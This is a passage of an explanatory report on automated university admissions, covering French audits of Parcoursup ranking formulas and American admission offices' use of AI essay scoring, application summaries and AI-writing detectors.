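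This method can reveal criteria that a committee never announced. Each course published the knowledge and skills it expected of applicants, but the auditors found that committees often gave weight to things these statements left out. The average mark in mathematics counted almost everywhere, even on courses that had not mentioned it. Two Paris law faculties published much the same expectations, but one favoured the French exam and the other history and geography, so a pupil could not have known which subject to put extra work into.

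The settings changed little from year to year. Among school marks, the average weight of mathematics went from 0.19 in 2018 to 0.18 in 2019, and French stayed at 0.19. This suggests that committees did not rethink their formulas after the first season, although changes that cancel out would not affect the averages. The averages also don't show whether a committee tried several versions before choosing one. The tool records each use, so someone with access to the database might be able to find out.

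Few people have access to the tool's settings or the committees' rankings. When the auditors reported, the ministry was refusing to share either with researchers. It argued that the data belonged to the universities and schools, and that it only processed it on their behalf. The auditors disagreed, pointing out that the ministry's own decree on research data listed the rankings among the information to be shared.

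### Did anyone open the files?

In 2020 a group of sociologists claimed in *Le Monde* that teaching teams opened few files or none. By contrast, the ministry, as quoted by Courbon and Gumbs, describes the tool as a "secondary aid" that committees should supplement by judging the files and, above all, by deliberating.

The ethics committee's first account was closer to the ministry's. Lenoir and colleagues wrote that one or two members of an admissions committee usually took charge of each file, and that the committee then made sure they had judged by the same standards. Lenoir and colleagues had met university leaders and other officials, who could explain how an admissions committee was meant to work but were not well placed to know how individual files were handled when there were 2,000 or more.

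For the busiest courses, the auditors' evidence supports the sociologists. The auditors examined 191 non-selective degrees where competition for places was strongest. The motivation letter had much influence in only one, a sociology degree, where its weight was about 20%. On the typical degree in this group, criteria that are easy to automate accounted for 98% of the ranking. The auditors accepted that committee members deliberated when they chose the coefficients, but wrote that discussion after that could disappear or be limited to a few files with missing marks or documents.

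A weight of zero doesn't prove that nobody read the letters. The ethics committee said some letters had broken ties, but breaking a tie moves a candidate by only a place or two, an effect too small to show after rounding. The auditors could detect reading only if it changed the ranking in a way their variables captured.

The claim in *Le Monde* is also too strong if it applies to every course, because the auditors found that some committees, particularly those with few applications, ranked candidates entirely by hand. The claim is most convincing for courses with thousands of applications, where the auditors said that committees had a few weeks, or sometimes days, to finish a ranking during a month that included the Easter holidays.

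*Rapport au parlement* (Falque-Pierrotin, Berry and colleagues, 2020), the ethics committee's second report, states that the law requires admission committees to examine each file individually and so forbids automatic ranking. The auditors quoted this passage and questioned whether heavily automated committees complied with Article 22 of the GDPR. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had approved the system on the assumption that no committee's procedure was fully automated. But one of its officials told a Senate committee in 2019 that the CNIL was not 100% certain this was true in practice and could not check every institution.

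### Adjusting marks for the school

The auditors found that the applicant's school affected the ranking in about 20% of the most sought-after non-selective degrees. They counted any degree that gave the school a weight above 1%, so the effect may have been small in many cases. The ministry denied the practice existed. Its tool had no setting for the school, but a committee could add one afterwards. The president of Université Paris 5 told the auditors that in 2018 the university had adjusted some rankings so that candidates from certain Paris schools would not suffer for their teachers' reputedly harsh marking.

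Teachers have a reasonable argument for adjusting marks according to an applicant's school. Lenoir and colleagues reported that selective courses had long done so, on the grounds that a 12 out of 20 from one school could be worth an 18 from another. The auditors tested this by comparing pupils' marks in class with their *baccalauréat* results. They found that schools with strong pupils tended to mark more harshly, and schools with weak pupils more generously.

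However, the pattern was too weak to apply to individual schools. The auditors compared two Paris schools where many pupils earned top honours. One marked its pupils 1.2 points too low relative to their exam results, and the other marked slightly too high. Among schools where nobody earned top honours, some marked 1.8 points too high and others 1 point too low. A committee that gave every famous school a bonus would compensate some pupils for harsh marking they had not faced. The auditors found that some committees used reputation this way, as an arbitrary coefficient.

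They recommended hiding the school's name and giving committees the gap between its pupils' exam results and their class marks. If a school's pupils average 13 in class and 14.2 in the exam, the gap is 1.2, and a committee could treat a class mark of 14 from that school as a 15.2. Committees rank candidates before most exam results are known, so the gap would have to come from earlier pupils' results.

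This would avoid the main weakness of the formula Tiberj built for Sciences Po Bordeaux, which penalizes pupils for having strong classmates. The exam is marked outside the school, so a class of excellent pupils would do well in it and keep its high marks. But a single figure for a whole school can't account for differences between strict and generous history teachers at the same school, which Tiberj's method can do at least in part.

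The law is less clear than Tiberj's account of a ban suggests. According to Lenoir and colleagues, the ministry had asked non-selective courses not to use a candidate's school, but the law did not ban it. Days after their report came out, the Defender of Rights, an independent authority that deals with discrimination, took a stricter position in a decision that the auditors quote. The Defender said that committees could never reject candidates for coming from less prestigious schools, and that doing so could be discrimination if it excluded people because of where their school was.

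Together, these opinions seem to allow correcting for measured differences in marking, but not rewarding prestige. The auditors believed their own proposal was lawful. They also admitted that policing so many committees would be very hard, and asked heads of institutions to remind members of the rules and carry out rigorous checks.

The ethics committee made no recommendation on the subject in 2019. AFP's *Parcoursup, un rapport propose des pistes d'amélioration* (2022) reports that by 2022 the committee wanted schools to set common tests from shared question banks, so that selection committees would have some marks that did not depend on the school. The problem has probably become worse since then, because exams in pupils' specialist subjects now take place in June. That is too late for the selection committees, which have to rely even more on class marks.

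The rapporteurs Courbon and Gumbs heard opposing views on whether applications should name the pupil's school. Ministry officials and heads of institutions wanted to keep the name, partly because it lets courses give extra points to pupils from partner schools in poorer areas. Parents' federations and teachers' organizations wanted it removed because of the risk of discrimination, and Courbon and Gumbs agreed with them. Because courses can use the name to favour pupils from poorer areas, an estimate of how much the school counted, like the auditors', does not by itself show which pupils gained.

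In its seventh report, which Courbon and Gumbs quote, the ethics committee also favoured hiding the school's name, but only after schools had made their marking consistent. If the ministry hid the name first, admission committees would be comparing marks they knew to be unequal, with fewer ways to correct them. Courbon and Gumbs also proposed a single national marking standard, and regretted that the ministry's tool still ignored the class average.

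### Committees that refused to rank

In the first two seasons, some teachers rejected ranking altogether. Some departments refused to form a selection committee, and AEF info reported in 2019 that others protested by approving every application.

The national call algorithm could not send out an oversubscribed course's offers without a ranking. When departments refused to form committees to rank candidates, the head of the institution, who is responsible for the final ranking, could appoint other people to prepare it. The auditors found that this had happened at the Université de Bretagne Occidentale and at some Paris universities. The people appointed did not necessarily teach first-year students, or even the subject.

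The applicants were therefore still ranked, but by people who may have known less about the course. A historian asked to rank candidates for psychology has little basis for preferring one letter to another and good reason to sort by marks. The boycott may have made selection more mechanical on some courses whose teachers most objected to selection, though the auditors did not compare the results.

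Approving everyone was a milder protest. On a course with enough places, it made no practical difference. On an oversubscribed course, it meant the department considered all the candidates suitable and would not require any of them to take extra support, but it did not create more places. Courbon and Gumbs note that courses now have to fix their capacity at the start of the season, so a department can't add places in April for everyone it has approved.

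A department could approve 1,000 people for 300 places, but 700 of them would start on the waiting list, so someone still had to decide who would get the first offers. Giving every candidate the same mark would not have avoided this, because staff who use the ministry's tool have to break ties before it will produce a list.

Whether applicants on a waiting list got in depended on how many people ahead of them went elsewhere. The auditors considered the argument about ranking formulas largely pointless for non-selective degrees that exhaust their waiting lists and admit everyone. A protest did little harm to applicants for those degrees, but a low place in a ranking by substitutes could keep someone out of a heavily oversubscribed one.

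### Calls to publish the formulas

The auditors recommended publishing every local ranking procedure. These procedures are secret because the law treats selection committees much like exam juries, a comparison the auditors thought was wrong. Exam juries consist only of teachers and make the final decision on results, whereas selection committees prepare a provisional list for the head of the institution and sometimes include administrators. The auditors argued that if committee members mostly sort and complete files, there is no good reason to hide the settings they use.

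The spreadsheet shared by sports science degrees was already online, which showed that formulas could be published. It listed the points for each subject, for coaching experience and for the school's report. Few people seem to have objected, and most of the teachers the auditors met favoured transparency. In a survey for the audit, two thirds of candidates wanted the formulas published.

The ministry refused in December 2019, saying that publication would confuse people, who might think the tool alone decided who got in. This argument is weaker where the tool did almost all the ranking. After the Constitutional Council required institutions to publish their criteria at the end of each season, the ministry said in a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale that the result was a balanced compromise between transparency and secrecy.

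Applicants can now see much more than they could in 2019, including each course's broad weights and its yearly report. Since 2025 a simulator has also let them estimate their chances from previous years' results. But the exact formulas are still mostly secret. In 2023 the ethics committee said that candidates should know some of the scales used to rank them (Corbier, 2023, *Plusieurs pistes avancées pour améliorer Parcoursup*). A year later its president, Gilles Roussel, complained to News Tank, an education news service, that the committee had made the same point in several reports and that many improvements had not happened.

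In 2026 Courbon and Gumbs again called for publication of the formulas that produce the first ranking. The published percentages can be incomplete, as one case they heard about shows. A selective course had described motivation as "essential" and given it a weight of 15%. When a rejected pupil asked why, the reply seemed to rest entirely on marks and their coefficients and did not mention motivation.

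The course may have ignored its own criteria, or it may have used marks alone to eliminate most candidates and considered motivation only for the rest, much as Sciences Po Bordeaux read files only after its formula had made a first cut. In that case the 15% would apply only to the candidates who remained. Courbon and Gumbs proposed that courses state at which stage each criterion counts and prominently display any cut-off based on a computed rank. Some selective courses already disclose such a cut-off, but at the end of the yearly report, where few applicants are likely to look before they write their letters.

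## What universities and the press say about AI readers

The French auditors could compare the committees' announced criteria with their actual rankings. Most of the public evidence on the newer AI tools that read essays, transcripts and interviews in American admission offices comes from the universities themselves and from journalists.

### Virginia Tech's essay scores

Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short essays. Until 2025, two people scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third person read it if their scores were more than four points apart. Virginia Tech (2025) announced in July that an AI model would replace one of the two readers. A second person now reads an essay only if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points.

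According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), Louis Hickman, a psychologist at the university, led the team that built the model. The university says the AI's job is to confirm the human reader's score, and promises that admission staff make all final decisions. Gecker (2025) reports in an Associated Press article, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it to*, that the team trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric.

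If a reader gives an essay 8 and the AI gives it 5, a second person reads it because the scores differ by more than two points. If the AI gives it 6, no second person reads it. Under the old rule, an 8 and a 5 from two human readers would not have brought in a third. The new threshold is stricter, but most essays may now have only one human reader, whereas every essay used to have two.

Virginia Tech doesn't explain in its announcement or FAQ which score then goes into the file. If the reader gives an 8 and the AI a 6, the recorded score could be the reader's 8 or the average, 7. A university spokesman told WSLS (2025), a local television station, that grading and scoring are "by people and people alone". That can't be right if the university averages the two scores. Even if the reader's 8 stands, the AI's score has determined that no second person reads the essay.

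Neither the announcement nor the FAQ estimates the share of essays that go to a second person, which would help explain a lot about how the system works. The university's figures for time saved offer a clue. Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrolment, told Gecker that readers average two minutes an essay and that the AI would save at least 8,000 hours. The previous season's 57,622 applicants would have written about 230,000 essays, so removing one human reading of each would save about 7,700 hours. That is less than Espinoza's figure, even without subtracting the time spent rereading disputed essays. If the AI and the reader disagreed on 20% of essays, the second readings would take about 1,500 hours. The university may have expected few disagreements or left them out of the estimate, although it would also need fewer third readings than before.

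A low share would not prove that the scores were good, because a model trained on past scores could learn the readers' prejudices, as the program at St George's did. If the reader and the AI make the same mistake, under the rule nobody else reads the essay. The university could check for this by giving a random sample of undisputed essays to a second person who doesn't know the earlier scores.

Research on other kinds of essay suggests where AI and human readers might disagree. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found that language models without special training agreed only weakly with human graders and tended to score short or underdeveloped essays higher. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* reported a study of 50 undergraduate bioscience essays in which ChatGPT marked weak essays higher and strong ones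 lower than humans did. Virginia Tech trained its model for the task, so it may do better. But if its model also avoids extreme scores, the best and worst essays will be the most likely to get a second human reader.

Readers could then avoid being checked by avoiding extreme scores themselves. A reader who gives every essay a 7 stays within two points of any AI score from 5 to 9, without having to know what the AI gave. Some Korean professors knew about a similar check on their marks and thought about how far they could go before triggering it. Nobody has documented this at Virginia Tech, and several questions would have to be answered first:

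- Can readers see the AI's score before they enter their own?
- Have their scores moved towards the middle of the scale since the AI arrived?
- Does the second person know the two earlier scores, and how often does that person side with the AI?

Most public information about the first season concerns speed. Virginia Tech hoped to send decisions in late January, a month earlier than usual. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reported that thousands of students across the country would hear sooner because of AI. The published description of EDUCAUSE's September conference session, *Behind the Algorithm* (2026), lists "outcomes observed" at Virginia Tech and Georgia Tech as a topic but contains no figures.

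### North Carolina's automatic score

The Daily Tar Heel, the student newspaper at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC), was the first to report, in January 2025, that the university was scoring applicants' essays by computer. *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (2025) drew on internal guidelines for readers and on the accounts of students who had used FERPA, the student records law, to see their own admission files. The newspaper's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025) described a contract showing that UNC had used the software since 2019.

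The software, Project Essay Grade, comes from Measurement Incorporated. It compares features of an essay with those of essays that people have graded, and predicts a score from 1 to 4. UNC supplied scores from its strongest evaluators to train it. The result covers grammar, vocabulary, sentence structure and length, and appears on the reader's screen.

According to the 2022–23 guidelines, the score might give readers an idea of the writing, but reading the whole essay would give them a more accurate one. Rachelle Feldman, the vice provost for enrolment, said readers could override the score and that she didn't think a decision would ever rest on it alone. UNC said an evaluator reads every essay.

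Other documents describe a more definite role for the score. In presentations dated 6 January 2023, the admission office said it needed to change 1,325 decisions to meet its targets. It had to move 700 state residents from admission to the waiting list or rejection, move another 450 from the waiting list to rejection, and admit 175 international applicants it had not planned to. The Daily Tar Heel reports that the office told readers to pay attention to the automatic essay scores, extracurricular activities and personal qualities when reversing decisions.

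This doesn't break the rule Feldman described, because the score was one of several factors. But it does make the score more important than calling it a basic grammar check suggests. A staff member had told one student that the essay score mattered little to the final decision. That could be true for most applicants but wrong for someone among the 700. To find out, a researcher would need to compare the residents who lost their places with similar applicants who kept theirs.

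UNC has also given two purposes for the score that are hard to reconcile. Feldman said it let evaluators focus more on an essay's content and less on its grammar. In The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025), the university described it as a data point that helps reviewers validate their own scoring. But an evaluator who has stopped judging grammar has no score of their own to validate, and little reason to override the computer's. An observer would want to know how often evaluators override the score, and whether they finish reading an essay that the software has given a 1.

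*2026-27 UNC Chapel Hill Supplemental Essays* (2026), a guide by the consultancy College Transitions, reports that UNC dropped its two short-answer questions for the 2026–27 season. That leaves the main essay on the Common App, a form that many colleges share, which UNC says its AI programs assess. If the score looks wrong, an admission reader can no longer compare the essay with two short answers by the same applicant.

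### Interviews, transcripts and summaries

Other universities have described their tools more briefly. The first three descriptions in this table come from Gecker, who reported on tools that universities were introducing or testing in autumn 2025. The last comes from a local television report, ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges in the application*.

| University | Stated practice | Questions for an observer |
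|---|---|---|
| Caltech | An AI chatbot interviews applicants on video about research they have submitted, and faculty review the interview | Do faculty watch the whole recording? Does the software show them a score or summary first? |
| Georgia Tech | AI reads transfer students' college transcripts, so staff no longer enter each course by hand | How often does anyone compare the result with the original? |
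| Stony Brook | The university is testing AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters | Do officers still open the letters? |
| North Carolina State | AI summarizes key data from the application, then a person reads the essay and reviews the whole file | How much of the file does that person read after seeing the summary? |

Richard Beatty, an enrolment official at Stony Brook, hopes that summaries will draw attention to circumstances that might explain a bad year of grades, such as an illness or a parent's death. An officer in a hurry could easily miss a sentence about this on the second page of a letter, but a summary could also leave it out.

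Staff may also use tools that their office has not approved. For example, an officer could paste recommendation letters into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the main points. None of these reports documents anyone doing so. The admission software would probably not record it, so a researcher would have to watch people work or ask them in confidence.

Professional guidance offers little help with such details. The National Association for College Admission Counseling added a section on AI to its ethics guide in 2025, and Gecker quotes its advice that colleges use AI in line with "transparency, integrity, fairness and respect for student dignity". It is hard to tell from this whether an officer who reads only the summary of a letter is following the guide.

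### Software that looks for AI-written essays

Admission offices can also use software to estimate whether a chatbot wrote an essay, though their policies vary. GradPilot's *Which Colleges Use AI to Read Essays (2026)?* reports that Brigham Young University runs such software and that the University of California checks for plagiarism and can disqualify AI-generated content, while the University of Wisconsin–Madison says it doesn't use AI detection. GradPilot offers applicants its own AI detection, so it has an interest in their worrying about being flagged.

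Some staff rely on their own reading. Kedra Ishop, then in charge of enrolment at the University of Southern California, told USC that officers check whether an applicant's voice is consistent across the file. The Kenyon dean in the same article thought his office probably couldn't tell whether a student had used ChatGPT.

Detectors can be very accurate in tests. *AI in College Admissions Research* (Thacker, 2026), another GradPilot article, reports that classifiers in a January 2026 Cornell study separated human from AI-written essays with an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines the share of AI-written essays that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. Real applications are harder to classify, because an applicant may write a draft and ask a chatbot to improve a few sentences.

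The reliability of a flag also depends on how many applicants used AI. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 900 of them and 90 human essays, so about one flag in eleven is wrong. If only 200 are AI-written, it flags 180 of them and 98 human essays, so more than a third of the flags are wrong. An admissions office can't know which case it is in, and if it treated every flag as proof, it would accuse 98 innocent applicants in the second case.

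False accusations of AI use seem to occur, though there is no good count of them in admission. The Daily Tar Heel quotes a college counsellor who knew students whose essays had been flagged by mistake. In October 2026, NPR reported on writers who said they had been wrongly accused after editors used imperfect detectors (Johnston 2026, *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*).

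In the same month, Anderson (2026) complained in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* that colleges don't typically disclose how their AI detection works. Anderson teaches writing to low-income applicants who would be the first in their families to attend college. The Common App treats AI-generated content as fraud, yet some colleges let applicants use AI to support their own ideas, and others allow proofreading tools. Some of Anderson's students want to learn how chatbots write so they can avoid sounding like one. The article is an opinion piece, and its claim about disclosure comes from an admission consultancy, but the conflicting policies do make it harder to apply to several colleges.

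How an office handles a flagged essay matters at least as much as the error rate, including whether a second person reads the essay and whether the applicant can respond. An officer who suspects a chatbot wrote the essay but doesn't want to start a fraud case could instead give the applicant a lower personal rating. If the office has a formal procedure for suspected fraud, this would be a workaround, and the applicant would never learn of the suspicion. No source here documents an officer doing this.

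### How many colleges use AI?

The most widely repeated figure is that about half of admission offices use AI. Lee and colleagues attribute it to industry surveys. Intelligent.com, which publishes college guides, ran one such survey in September 2023, according to Volt, a higher education website. Half of the 399 education professionals surveyed said their school's admission office already used AI, and 82% said it would by 2024.

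These figures are weak. The 399 people surveyed may come from fewer than 399 colleges, since a large university may have several employees in the sample. "Using AI" can mean using a chatbot that answers questions about deadlines. Companies that publish such surveys also benefit from a striking result, because journalists and other companies repeat it. GradPilot gives the same 50% figure on a page for applicants, but adds that most of this use involves transcripts and recommendation letters.

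Narrower questions produce much lower figures. The College Board survey put the share of colleges that use AI to review written materials at under 5%. The Daily Tar Heel cites a figure of 17% from Inside Higher Ed for AI in admission generally. The three figures don't necessarily conflict, since the surveys asked different people about different things, but none shows how many applicants had an essay scored by a machine.

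Colleges also have a reason to keep quiet. UNC received heavy criticism after the newspaper's first report. Espinoza told Gecker that several colleges were interested in Virginia Tech's system but wanted to see how people reacted to it first.
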